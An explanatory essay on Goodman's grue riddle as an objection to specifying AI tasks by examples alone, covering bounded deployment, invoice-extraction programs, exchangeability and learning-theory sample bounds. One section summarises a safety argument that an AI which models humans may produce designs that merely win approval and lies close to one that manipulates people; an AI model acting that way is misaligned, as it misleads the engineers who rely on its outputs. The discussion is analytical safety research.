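# Bounded deployment as a reply to the grue objection against specifying tasks by examples alone

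## What is the grue objection to specifying by examples, and what is the reply?

Example-only specification means telling an AI system what to do by giving it pairs of inputs and correct outputs, with no description of the task in words. Any finite set of examples fits many rules that give different outputs on inputs outside the set, and nothing in the examples shows which rule the person intended. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its most famous form in the mid-twentieth century with an invented colour word, "grue". The grue objection, which builds on his argument, is that examples alone cannot specify a task.

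One reply starts from the fact that a system with a narrow job never receives most of the inputs it could in principle accept. A program that processes one company's invoices has to match the intended rule only on those invoices, so it doesn't matter what it would do with a chess position or a Latin ode. The reply has no standard name or canonical statement, and its parts are spread across the philosophy of induction, learning theory and the engineering of tools that write programs from examples.

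### Goodman's riddle

Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, supposes that every emerald examined before some time t is green. These observations support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a thing as grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the same observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue equally well. Yet the two hypotheses conflict about emeralds first examined after t, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

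No emerald changes colour in Goodman's version of the riddle. Some retellings do involve a change: *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines grue as green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. The riddle still arises under that definition, but Goodman's is closer to the situation of someone who specifies by example, because his time t divides the cases people have checked from those they have not.

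Goodman shows that the subject of a hypothesis can be altered in the same way as its colour word. He defines "emerose" to apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, which by the same reasoning supports the prediction that roses examined after t will be blue. With a suitable predicate, one can get equal support for any prediction about anything.

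Goodman's worry differs from David Hume's older one, which was about what entitles us to infer the future from the past at all. Goodman accepts that some generalisations gain support from their instances and others do not. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, whereas finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son tells us nothing about the man in the next seat. Goodman cannot find a general way to tell the two kinds of generalisation apart. Someone who specifies by example has the same difficulty, because even though she knows which rule she means, her examples do not single it out.

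Mentioning a date does not by itself disqualify a rule, because which predicates look temporal depends on which ones we start from. This answers most people's first reaction to "grue", which is that it is illegitimate because its definition mentions a time and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman's argument uses a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as her basic colour words would need "green" explained as applying to things examined before t if they are grue, and to other things if they are bleen. To her, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time, and that definition is correct, since a grue thing examined before t is green, and so is a bleen thing that nobody examined before t.

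Banning every hypothesis that has an equivalent naming a particular time or place does not help either, because it would rule out every hypothesis. "All grass is green", for example, is equivalent to "All grass in London or elsewhere is green". Appealing to simplicity has a similar problem. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that any theory can be reduced to a single very short law by defining a new symbol so that the whole theory amounts to setting that symbol to zero. Scorzato believes that limits on what we can measure directly offer a way out, but reports that no solution has won wide acceptance in seventy years.

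Goodman's own solution was entrenchment: roughly, we may project "green" onto new cases because people have long done so, whereas "grue" has no such record. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this solution has received surprisingly little attention. Even if it works as philosophy, it fits poorly with specifying tasks by examples alone, because it relies on facts about human language, which the person giving bare examples has decided to leave out.

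Aaronson and colleagues describe a neural network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, where the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. The training data fit both "cat or dog" and "cat or dog, with the answers swapped whenever that pixel is yellow", and a network could represent either rule about as easily. No one seriously expects a practical system to start calling cats dogs when that pixel is yellow. Some preference inside the learning method prevents this, since the examples fit both rules. The grue objection is that anyone who specifies a task by examples alone also relies on this preference, usually without having examined it.

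### Why anyone would leave language out

The obvious remedy is to describe the task in words. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give reasons why a builder of powerful AI might hesitate to do so. They urge researchers to put more effort into advanced systems that work without a human model, meaning a system's model of what people want or approve of, or of how people think and behave.

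Kumar and Garrabrant's main case is the design of a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers have an advanced AI system and are fairly confident, though not certain, that it is safe. They test it in isolation on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes. Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a good deal on whether the system models humans. If it does, a design may look good because the system is skilled at producing what people approve of, and human approval is the only test the engineers have applied. Looking good is better evidence of a good design when the system does not model humans. They compare this to an exam, where a high score is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student learned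 past papers instead of the material. They add that a system with an accurate model of people is close, in the space of possible systems, to one that manipulates them.

Giving up human models creates what Kumar and Garrabrant call the specification problem, which is how to specify the desired behaviour, and only that, in a complex domain. A system that models people can use the model to work out what its users probably meant. Without such a model, people must turn a useful task into a well-specified one that makes no reference to humans, either by themselves or with tools that do not model people. The obvious way is to write down an explicit objective, but Kumar and Garrabrant concede that such objectives are fragile, because people tend to leave out things they care about.

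Specifying a task by input-output examples is attractive because the system never has to interpret a sentence. A person can choose the examples, check them and give them to the system. To follow an instruction in ordinary language, a system has to work out what the speaker meant, and one that learned to do this from human writing has probably also learned a lot about humans. Kumar and Garrabrant judge that training on human text and video is significantly more likely to produce human models than training in a computer-generated environment. They do not, however, propose examples as the solution.

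Examples still convey some information about people. Even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever composed them, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, and a transit system is designed for human riders. Specifying tasks by examples alone best suits a domain-restricted system, which is built for a single subject area and, in this case, has no models of human minds or of itself.

### Programs from examples

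Software engineers have used examples to specify tasks for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Programming by example is the automatic construction of a program from a few input-output pairs. Its best-known product, described in Gulwani and Jain's *Programming by Examples*, is Flash Fill, a feature Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types one or two reformatted names, and the software infers a program and fills in the rest of the column. Gulwani and Jain say that 99 percent of computer users cannot program. These people would find it extremely hard to write a logical specification but easy to give an example.

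They also acknowledge that too many programs match a small number of examples, and that asking for a large number defeats the purpose of the tool. In one of their cases, the user wants the year from a bibliographic note and supplies a single example, "Missing page numbers, 1993" with the output "1993". Both "extract the last number" and "extract the first number" fit this example. On the next note, "64-67, 1995", extracting the last number gives "1995", but extracting the first gives "64".

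Kumar, Guttula and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, sort such accidents into five kinds. One kind, which they call similar length ambiguity, arises when the wanted text has the same number of characters in every example, so nobody can tell whether the user wants a fixed number of characters or everything after some separator.

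Invoice numbers have just this defect. Suppose that from "INV-2024-0173" a user wants "0173". She supplies twenty examples, all from 2024, all with four-digit numbers and nothing after them. Three programs reproduce every one:

- Program A returns the last four characters.
- Program B returns everything after the second hyphen.
- Program C returns the last run of digits.

They differ once an invoice number has a fifth digit or a suffix.

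| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV-2024-0173 | 0173 | 0173 | 0173 |
| INV-2025-10000 | 0000 | 10000 | 10000 |
| INV-2025-0173-R | 73-R | 0173-R | 0173 |

All three are surviving programs, meaning that they reproduce all the examples given so far. A thousand more examples of the same sort would eliminate none of them, but adding "INV-2025-0173-R" with the output "0173" would eliminate both A and B. The user has to think of that example, though, and if she has never seen a suffix, she may have no view about what the output should be.

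A grue-like rule agrees with the intended rule on every example but differs from it on some other input. If the user means C, then A and B are both grue-like, though neither mentions a date and a hurried programmer might well write A. One stranger rule that also reproduces all twenty examples returns the last run of digits for invoices from 2024 but reverses that run for every later year, so "INV-2025-0173" yields "3710".

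In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) start from the fact that infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and disagree elsewhere. They make the problem solvable by adding a prior, which weights programs by how plausible they are before any examples are seen, and an input distribution, which determines on which inputs agreement with the target matters. Their prior comes from a language model, which is sensible for most purposes but awkward for a builder who wants no human models in the system. Goodman's riddle is about the prior, while the bounded deployment reply relies as much as possible on the input distribution.

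### The reply in two forms

Suppose the company issues fewer than ten thousand invoices a year and never uses suffixes. Then A, B and C give the same output on every invoice number the system will receive, so the builder can install whichever is convenient, no matter which one the user meant.

Goodman considers a related suggestion, that we need not worry about odd predicates like "grue" because nobody is likely to use them in making predictions. He grants that we get along well enough in daily life and scientific research without a theory of induction. But he argues that anyone who does want a theory cannot excuse its absurd results by saying that we can avoid them in practice. A builder can accept all of this, since she wants a working program and has no stake in the theory of confirmation. But she cannot simply rely on Goodman's concession, because people get along by using "green" rather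 than "grue", and a machine with no share in human language need not have that habit. So the reply has to restrict the inputs, whereas Goodman's imagined critic restricted the hypotheses.

Let f be the intended rule, h the rule the system has learned, and X the set of all possible inputs. The strictest standard is full agreement, meaning that h(x) = f(x) for every x in X. The reply lowers this standard in one of two ways.

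Let D be the deployment set, the inputs the system will receive in use. In the exact form, the learned rule h and the intended rule f satisfy h(x) = f(x) for every x in D.

**Error-rate form.** Let μ be the deployment distribution, which gives the frequency of each input in D. The learned rule h is wrong with probability at most a stated ε: Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, where x is drawn from μ.

The exact form is weaker than full agreement because it places no condition on inputs outside D. Program A satisfies the exact form for the small company, whichever of the three rules the user meant, and would still satisfy it if A returned gibberish for every five-digit number.

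The error-rate form also ignores everything outside D, but it tolerates some mistakes inside D. Suppose the user means C, no number reaches five digits, and one invoice in two hundred carries an "-R". Programs A and B each go wrong on exactly those invoices, an error rate of 0.5 percent. If ε is 1 percent, both pass the error-rate form, though both fail the exact form. In a year with four thousand invoices, each program would produce twenty wrong outputs. If "R" stands for "refund", all twenty would be on refunds, but the error rate wouldn't show this because it counts all mistakes equally. When ε is smaller than the probability of every member of D, a mistake on any one member would exceed the limit, so the error-rate form also requires exact agreement on D.

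Chan and Cotterell use two standards much like the reply's: an error of at most ε under the input distribution, and agreement on every member of a finite set. However, their finite set is a random sample used to check programs, while a deployment set contains every input the system will receive. They also give up full agreement for a reason independent of Goodman's argument. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two agree on all inputs, and no one can test infinitely many inputs one at a time. A programmer therefore could not in general certify full agreement even with the intended rule written out in front of her, so giving up that standard is no great weakness in the reply.

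Whether the lower standard is good enough depends on the job. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that most tools for choosing which examples to request from a user assume a fixed set of inputs and guarantee correctness only on those inputs. They imagine a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face but her own in her photographs. She edits one picture as an example, but blurring everyone who is not smiling, or everyone who is not blonde, would give the same result on that picture. A guarantee over a fixed album is enough if she only wants to process that album, but it does not cover photographs she takes later. Barnaby and colleagues want a program that stays correct on new data, so they ask the user multiple-choice questions in plain English. This brings back the language that the builder of a domain-restricted system was trying to avoid.

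Anyone who makes the reply must therefore show two things. The first is that the inputs stay bounded. If the small company issues its ten-thousandth invoice of the year, or an accountant starts adding "-R" to the numbers, the system will receive inputs outside the set on which A, B and C agree. Whether this happens depends on the company and its staff, and no property of the program can prevent it.

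The other is that the examples settle the outputs within the bounds. For the exact form, it is enough that the intended rule is among the surviving programs and that they all give the same output on each member of D, because any of them will then do. A bound on the inputs does not guarantee this. Suppose the inputs are a closed archive of three thousand invoices from 2024 and 2025. If some of them carry an "-R" and none of the twenty examples does, A, B and C still disagree about those invoices. Even if no invoice has a suffix, the examples settle the outputs only as long as A, B and C are the only candidates. If the candidates also include the program that reverses the digits after 2024, the examples no longer settle the output for any 2025 invoice whose number is not a palindrome. To exclude that program, the builder needs a restricted stock of candidates, a preference among them, or an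 assumption about how the examples were picked, such as that they are a random draw from the archive.

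## Does limiting the inputs remove the grue problem?

Limiting the inputs removes part of the grue problem. Suppose the company will retire its invoice program at the end of 2029. A learned rule that starts reversing digits in 2030 is grue-like, with the same switching date that Aaronson and colleagues give to "grue", but it will never cause an error because the program will never receive a 2030 invoice. The limit doesn't help with a rule that reverses the digits of every invoice after 2024, because that rule gets the first invoice of 2025 wrong and nearly every one after that.

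Limiting inputs to the deployment set D makes a grue-like rule harmless if all the rule's errors lie outside D, but it does nothing about errors inside D. How much of the problem remains therefore depends on where grue-like rules tend to go wrong. Goodman's definition can mislead here because readers naturally imagine his time t as a distant date that a short-lived system might never reach.

In 1973 the philosopher T. E. Wilkerson pointed out that the date in the definition of grue serves only to separate the emeralds in our sample from the others. We can drop the date and call a thing grue if it is green and in the sample, or blue and not in the sample. Wilkerson thought this removed the mystery from the riddle, since nobody should expect to project a predicate whose application depends on what is in the sample. But the new definition is awkward for the bounded deployment reply because it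 puts the switch from green to blue exactly where the examples end. Even if a builder shrinks D from a million inputs to ten, a rule of this kind gives the wrong output for any of the ten that is not among the examples.

### Counting the rules that fit

The company also wants to know which of its old invoices needed a second signature. There are thirty in a drawer, and a clerk has marked twenty of them "yes" or "no". The other ten can be marked in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all of which fit the clerk's twenty examples. Infinitely many programs reproduce those examples, but on these thirty invoices each program's output matches one of the 1,024 labellings. Any given unmarked invoice is labelled "yes" in 512 of them and "no" in the other 512.

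Suppose the company now throws away seven of the ten unmarked invoices. Only eight labellings are left, and each remaining invoice is "yes" in four of them and "no" in the other four. Someone who guesses is more likely to get all three right than all ten, but her odds on any single invoice are still even.

In general, suppose D contains u inputs that were not among the examples, and there are q possible outputs. Then q^u labellings of D fit the examples. If we pick one unseen input and one output for it, q^(u−1) of these labellings assign that output to that input, a share of 1/q. This share does not depend on u, so the size of the deployment set does not affect the odds for any one unseen input.

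This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a version for finite sets of inputs and outputs by counting, and traces the family of results back to Hume and Goodman. In *Gruesome predictions* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates it with emeralds. A reasoner who gives every sequence of colours the same prior probability, and then sees that the first 99 of 100 emeralds are green, must still assign a probability of 1/2 to the last one being green. George Boole noticed this in 1854. The no-free-lunch theorem adds that, with such a prior, every learning algorithm has the same expected accuracy.

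Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with an entry for every possible target rule. Roughly, one vector holds the weight the learner gives each rule, the other holds each rule's actual probability, and the learner does well to the extent that the two line up. Wolpert applies this to cross-validation, in which a researcher sets some examples aside, trains on the rest, and keeps whichever rule does best on the ones set aside. Scientists' preference for this method must correspond to some bias about which rules are probable. A builder might also try cross-validation first against grue-like rules, but it fails against Wilkerson's kind, which switch where the collection of examples ends. The examples she sets aside come from that same collection, so such a rule will pass any test she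 can make from them.

The obvious complaint is that nobody believes all labellings are equally probable. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this precise by arguing that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which learning problems the real world supplies and how well they match the learner's bias, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning on data whose labels are simple. That seems right, and it probably explains much of why working systems don't generalise in grue-like ways. But the help comes from a preference among rules, which the builder would have needed just as much with ten million inputs as with ten. That preference also brings back Scorzato's difficulty that what counts as simple depends on the choice of symbols.

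Limiting the inputs removes the grue problem completely only when every member of D was an example. For instance, an engineer can demonstrate the right response to each of the dozen buttons on a lift panel, and a lookup table is then exactly correct. In the formula, u is 0, so only one labelling is left.

A bound is also enough if all the admissible rules agree on D, as programs A, B and C do for the small company that never uses suffixes. But if every function from inputs to outputs is admissible, the rules can agree only when D contains no unseen input. For them to agree on unseen inputs, the builder must have limited the admissible rules beforehand, for example by searching only programs in a small language that has no instruction for reversing text.

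### The same idea in learning theory

The reply has a precedent in statistical learning theory. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, one of the field's founders, advised against solving a more general and harder problem as a step towards the one you care about. Cherkassky (2007), in a conference tutorial, presents this as the "Keep-It-Direct Principle". The tutorial connects it with the difference between identifying a system, which means finding its true function, and imitating it, which requires only matching its outputs. A builder who cares only that h matches f on D is an imitator in this sense.

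Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston turned the advice into an algorithm. It takes a set of training pairs and a list of test inputs, and estimates the outputs at those test inputs without first estimating a function for all inputs. They report that this approach, called transduction, can be more accurate than estimating a general function first. But a transductive method that has to mark the ten invoices in the drawer must still choose among the same 1,024 labellings as any other method, and to do that it needs something that connects the test inputs to the examples.

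Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni brought Vapnik's theory into philosophy. In *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction*, they contrast it with approaches that begin from a known subjective probability distribution. Statistical learning theory begins from an unknown objective distribution that governs both the data and the new cases, and the goal is to do as well as possible on the new cases. So Vapnik's maxim comes from a theory in which examples and new cases already share a source. According to Aaronson and colleagues, the learning theory of the 1980s explains why a learner with enough data from one distribution does well on further data from the same distribution. When the test distribution is different, they say, success depends on which hypotheses the learner favours by default, even when both distributions, the sample and the class of hypotheses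 are fixed.

Drawing the examples from the same source as the program's later inputs helps to rule out grue-like programs. Suppose half of the three thousand invoices in the archive date from 2025. If the builder draws twenty examples at random from the whole archive, the chance that none is from 2025 is less than one in a million, and almost any 2025 invoice would eliminate the program that reverses digits after 2024. No number of examples from the 2024 folder could eliminate it. A random draw is much less likely to catch rare differences. If one invoice in two hundred carries an "-R", twenty random examples will miss all of them about nine times in ten, so the number of examples matters as well as how the builder picks them.

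Some alignment researchers have wanted to rely on generalisation of this kind. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, considers a set of past cases with known answers and a set of new questions, such as forecasts from the last few years and questions about the next few. The standard approach is to train a neural network on the past cases and apply it to the new questions. This depends on whatever bias the training method happens to have, which Christiano calls "somewhat strange" and regards as a safety problem. In a simple version of his alternative, people study the past cases and write forecasts for a random selection of the new questions. The network learns to predict these forecasts and then handles the remaining questions. It only has to generalise from a random sample of the new questions to the rest, because people have already generalised from the past to the future.

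A builder who wants to avoid models of humans cannot adopt all of this approach, because the network learns to predict human judgements. She can still copy its sampling method by drawing her example inputs at random from the inputs the system will handle.

In the discussion under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a problem that remains even with perfect sampling. A model might train on N answers and then answer 10N more questions from the same pool, where each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic. It would get through training without a catastrophe about nine times in ten, but would have roughly a 63 percent chance of causing at least one in deployment. Christiano agreed that sampling bounds only average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training need another remedy. He also granted that in the real world the distribution will change between training and deployment.

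### What a random draw does to grue

The reply has been missing the fair-sample assumption, that examples and deployment inputs come from the same source in the same way, so their order carries no information. *Random Emeralds*, by Neth, shows how much this assumption helps against grue for a Bayesian, who starts with prior probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. The green and grue hypotheses fit the observations equally well, so she can treat them differently only through her priors, and a low prior for grue can look like prejudice. Neth aims to justify that low prior.

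He considers n emeralds, each either green or blue, which someone will observe one at a time until none is left. His argument has two premises:

- **Random sampling.** Every order in which the person could observe the emeralds is equally likely.
- **Observation-independence.** Learning which emeralds are green gives no information about when anyone will observe them. For any set G of green emeralds and any order o, P(G and o) = P(G) × P(o).

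Together they entail exchangeability, which means that any two colour sequences with the same number of greens are equally probable. To prove this, suppose we know which k of the n emeralds are green. Every colour sequence with k greens then arises from the same number of observation orders, k!(n−k)!, because shuffling the green emeralds among themselves, or the blue ones among themselves, leaves the sequence unchanged. All orders are equally likely, and learning which emeralds are green does not change that, so the sequences are equally likely too. Averaging over all the possible sets of green emeralds gives the general result.

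If all n emeralds are grue, then the first k are green and the rest are blue, which is just one of the possible sequences with exactly k greens. There are "n choose k" such sequences, or n!/(k!(n−k)!), and exchangeability makes them all equally probable. So the prior probability that all the emeralds are grue is at most 1/(n choose k), and it is that high only for someone who is certain that exactly k are green. Neth gives figures for the case where the switch comes after the fifth emerald.

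| Emeralds observed in total | Highest possible prior for "first five green, the rest blue" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1/252 |
| 20 | 1/15,504 |
| 50 | 1/2,118,760 |

"All emeralds are green" has no such ceiling, because n green emeralds produce the same sequence in any order. A reasoner can be certain of it without violating exchangeability.

The same argument applies to invoices. An invoice is green if the user wants its digits in the usual order, and blue if she wants them reversed. If twenty examples are drawn at random from the archive of three thousand, the hypothesis that those twenty are green and the other 2,980 are blue has a prior below 1 in 10⁵¹. Wilkerson's definition was a problem for the reply because it puts the switch exactly where the examples end. Under a random draw, that same feature makes the hypothesis extremely improbable, because what the user wants would have to change at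 a boundary set by chance alone.

A defender of grue will try to reverse this argument by describing the emeralds as grue or bleen and assuming exchangeability for sequences of grue and bleen. "All emeralds are green" then becomes the sequence that switches, with k grue emeralds followed by bleen ones, so the tiny upper bound applies to its probability.

Neth replies that exchangeability for grue does not follow from random sampling. He takes two emeralds and counts one as grue if it is observed first and green, or observed second and blue. Someone could know that the emeralds were drawn at random and still think it 60 percent likely that both are blue and 40 percent likely that both are green. Two green emeralds are a grue one followed by a bleen one, and two blue emeralds are a bleen one followed by a grue one. Exchangeability for grue would require these two sequences to be equally probable,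 which would rule out the 60/40 split even though random sampling allows it.

The asymmetry also doesn't depend on which words are basic. If this person learns that a certain emerald is green, she still thinks it equally likely to come first or second. If she learns that it is grue, her probability that it comes second rises to 0.6, because it must be either green and first or blue and second, and she thinks blue more likely. She can therefore learn something about an emerald's place in the order from whether it is grue, and a native speaker of grue with the same opinions about the emeralds would have to agree.

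A defender of grue can still insist that green is the property that depends on when people look. This is consistent with the axioms of probability. Neth thinks it is close to believing in magic, because it posits an inexplicable correlation between the colours of emeralds and when they are observed. He says little about what ultimately grounds our belief that colours are independent of observation, and allows that it may have no objective ground.

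### What exchangeability leaves open

Neth's ceiling applies to only one hypothesis and does not imply that the next emerald will be green. Neth notes in *Gruesome predictions* that the uniform prior, which gives every colour sequence the same probability, is exchangeable in terms of both green and grue. Under this prior, "all grue" and "all green" are equally probable, and both are very improbable. A builder with this prior would learn nothing about the remaining invoices from her examples, however fairly she drew them.

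To learn, a reasoner must also give extra weight to uniform answers. One way is to treat each possible number of green emeralds as equally likely. With two emeralds, "both green", "both blue" and "one of each" then each have probability 1/3. After one green emerald, the probability that the next is green is 2/3. With four emeralds, "all green" has a prior probability of 1/5, while "two green, then two blue" has 1/30. If the reasoner instead treats each possible number of grue emeralds as equally likely, one green emerald lowers the probability that the second is green to 1/3. Exchangeability for green rules out this second prior only when there are three or more emeralds.

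Learning theorists don't need a prior of this kind if they limit the candidates instead. If the builder writes down a short list of programs before she draws any examples, the examples test each program fairly, whatever rule the user has in mind. A program that is wrong on half the archive will hardly ever match all twenty random examples. A program that is right on only the twenty examples drawn would have to be on the list already, and nobody could have written it without knowing which twenty the draw would pick. But if she admits every function as a candidate, that program is always among them. The fair-sample assumption therefore cannot replace a limit or preference among rules, though it allows the limit to be a good deal looser than it would otherwise have to be.

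Exchangeable priors also ignore order, so they miss real patterns in it. If the emeralds alternate between green and blue indefinitely, a reasoner who treats all colour frequencies as equally likely will keep assigning a probability of about 1/2 to the next one being green. A user may also want a rule that depends on the date, since companies do sometimes change their numbering on the first of January.

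### Independence as a fact

Neth treats random sampling and observation-independence as conditions on a reasoner's prior, and he says explicitly that they are not facts about the world. Those conditions may be enough for a theory of rational belief, but a builder needs more, because believing that she sampled fairly does not make the system's outputs correct.

Other philosophers have looked for the independence in the world. Jared Warren's *Counterfactuals and Grue* defends a family of answers that depend on what would have happened if nobody had looked. An observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. Frank Jackson, who introduced this approach in 1975, held that we may not project "grue" because we know that the emeralds would not have been grue if unobserved. Samir Okasha and Alfred Schramm require only that we believe such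 counterfactuals, while Peter Godfrey-Smith requires them to be true.

Warren sorts out these differences by distinguishing two challenges. The internal challenge is to explain why we are justified in projecting "green", given what we believe. The external challenge is to explain what about the world makes this a good way to proceed, whether or not we know about it. The builder has to meet the external challenge. If she reasonably but wrongly believes that her examples are typical, she has met the internal challenge, but her program will still misread the invoices.

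Independence can also fail when the observed property depends on something other than being observed. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters, all of them red, should not conclude that all lobsters are red. Program A's perfect record on the twenty invoices likewise depended on every number ending in four digits. Warren also asks whether the way of collecting a sample could have reached every member of the population. Someone who gathers emeralds only in North America should not conclude that all emeralds are in North America. Similarly, a clerk who takes his examples from the 2024 folder could not have picked an invoice from 2025.

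Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst have objected that the grue speaker can assert the opposite, that an unobserved emerald would have been blue and therefore still grue. Warren answers that this is unlike Goodman's trick with "bleen". Both sides can accept Goodman's definition of "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", but a disagreement about whether an emerald's colour depends on someone looking at it is a disagreement about physics.

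Dorst tries to avoid this with a grue speaker who accepts all our physics and disagrees with us only about which possible worlds are similar to ours. Warren responds with a "grue" that switches at the start of 2020. Its defenders can now take an emerald that nobody had observed before then and deduce that it is blue, but when they look at it, they will see that it is green.

### Time as an input

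The builder can seldom wait and look, since she wants to know about next year's invoices before they arrive. Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, connects this situation with covariate shift, the machine-learning term for a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. If time counts as an input, projecting any regularity into the future involves such a shift. Examples always come before deployment, so their dates never overlap with those of the deployment inputs, however narrow the system's job is otherwise.

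We usually avoid the problem by leaving time off the list of inputs. Corfield compares this with predicting how fast people run from their age, height and weight, where nobody thinks of counting the whorls in their fingerprints. In another case, the top-left pixel is dark in 80 percent of the training images of handwritten digits but in only 20 percent of the test images. If the pixel has no bearing on which digit is shown, we can ignore it, and the training and test sets may match again. But we would be much less confident about ignoring it if we had the same numbers with meaningless labels. Corfield thinks that background knowledge makes the difference. We know enough mineralogy and optics to see no conceivable link between an emerald's colour and the date when someone first observes it. But we know that the colour of leaves is linked to the date, so after seeing green leaves in May, June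 and July we don't expect them in November.

Corfield also describes the situation in terms of exchangeability. The training data may be exchangeable among themselves, and so may the test data, without the combined data being exchangeable. If every item carries a tag, such as Wilkerson's "in the sample", that marks it as training or test, and the learner treats items with different tags as far apart, it can learn nothing about the test items from the training items.

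A narrow system has an advantage here because its input may not include the tag. A program that receives just an invoice number can distinguish new cases from the examples only by some mark in the number, such as the year, or by storing the examples, and the builder can check for both.

With the closed archive she can go further and make the fair-sample assumption true. All three thousand invoices exist, so she can draw twenty at random and ask the user for the right outputs, and the year will no longer separate the examples from the rest. She cannot draw from next year's invoices. If she uses this year's instead, she assumes that the right output does not change over time and that the new invoices will come in much the same mix as the old. She may have excellent grounds for these assumptions, but they are factual claims about the company, its staff and its customers, and they could turn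 out false however carefully she picked the twenty.

Christiano argues in *Low-stakes alignment* that a shift between past and future decisions need not worry us if each decision matters little and the developers keep retraining on new data. The system may behave poorly for a while after a change, but it will eventually adapt, and the total harm stays small. The invoice program would meet these conditions if someone kept supplying correct outputs after deployment and no single misread invoice did serious damage before the next round of training.

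## How many examples are needed, and which errors remain?

If the builder draws her examples at random from the inputs the program will process, as she can with the closed archive, the fair-sample assumption is true. She can then use learning theory to work out how many examples to draw. The number depends on how many candidate programs she allows, how often the chosen program may be wrong, and how sure she wants to be that it stays within that limit.

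### A bound for a finite list of programs

Let H be a list of candidate programs that the builder fixes before she draws any examples, and let |H| be the number of programs on it. Let ε be the highest error rate she will accept and δ the risk she will run of ending up with something worse. The argument has four steps:

1. Take one program whose error rate is above ε. It matches the user's output on a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
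2. It matches n independent random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. The chance that at least one such program on the list matches all n examples is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, and so no greater than |H| × e^(−εn). This holds even if the programs tend to make the same mistakes.
4. To keep this chance at or below δ, she needs n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

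With that many examples, the chance that any surviving program has an error rate above ε is at most δ, so she can install any of them.

Suppose the candidates are all the programs that can be written in 30 bits, so there are 2³⁰, or about a billion. The builder wants at most 1 percent error with 95 percent confidence, so ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Then ln|H| is 20.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and she needs about 2,380 examples. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 more, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. Lowering the error limit to 0.1 percent has a much larger effect, raising the requirement to about 23,800 examples.

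Someone using Flash Fill gives two or three examples. With n = 3 and the same billion programs, the formula limits the error rate to 793 percent, which rules out nothing. Without the rounding in step 2, the limit is 99.96 percent, which is hardly better. So when a tool with a large stock of programs succeeds from three examples, this bound cannot explain why. The bound is more useful if A, B and C are the only candidates, since twenty random invoices then put the error rate below about 20 percent.

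The bound is also of little use for the archive of three thousand invoices. If the builder never draws the same invoice twice, she needs about 1,600 examples instead of 2,380, but that is still more than half the archive, and a clerk who has done that many by hand could reasonably do the rest. Random examples are more useful when the deployment set contains a very large number of similar items.

All this assumes that some program on the list matches every example. If none does, perhaps because the clerk made a few mistakes, the builder may settle for the program with the fewest mismatches. She then needs every program's error rate on the examples to be close to its true error rate. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, gives the standard result: with n examples, the chance that at least one of M programs has a gap of ε or more between the two rates is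 at most 2M × e^(−2ε²n). For the same billion programs, she needs about 122,000 examples to be 95 percent confident that every gap is under one percentage point.

### Counting labellings instead of programs

If the list is infinite, ln|H| is infinite and the bound gives no finite limit. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the different combinations of answers that the rules can give on a set of examples of a given size, since many rules give the same answers on the same set.

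Infinitely many rules for deciding whether an invoice needs a second signature have the form "yes if the total is above T", one for each T. Some of these rules answer "yes" to a given invoice and others answer "no", but none answers "yes" to a £100 invoice and "no" to a £900 one. A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, and rules of the form "yes if the total is between S and T" have a VC dimension of 2.

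Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's “Reliable Reasoning”*, describes VC dimension as a measure of "wiggle room", very loosely the number of data points a family of rules can always accommodate. VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable quantities in a formula. The family of sine curves sin(αx) has only one such quantity, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit arbitrarily large sets of points however we label them.

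Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) state the central theorem in their review of Harman and Kulkarni's *Reliable Reasoning*. If a class of rules has finite VC dimension, we can calculate how many random examples make the best-fitting rule as close as we like to the best rule in the class, with as high a probability as we like. No such number exists if the VC dimension is infinite. Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that, in the finite case, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

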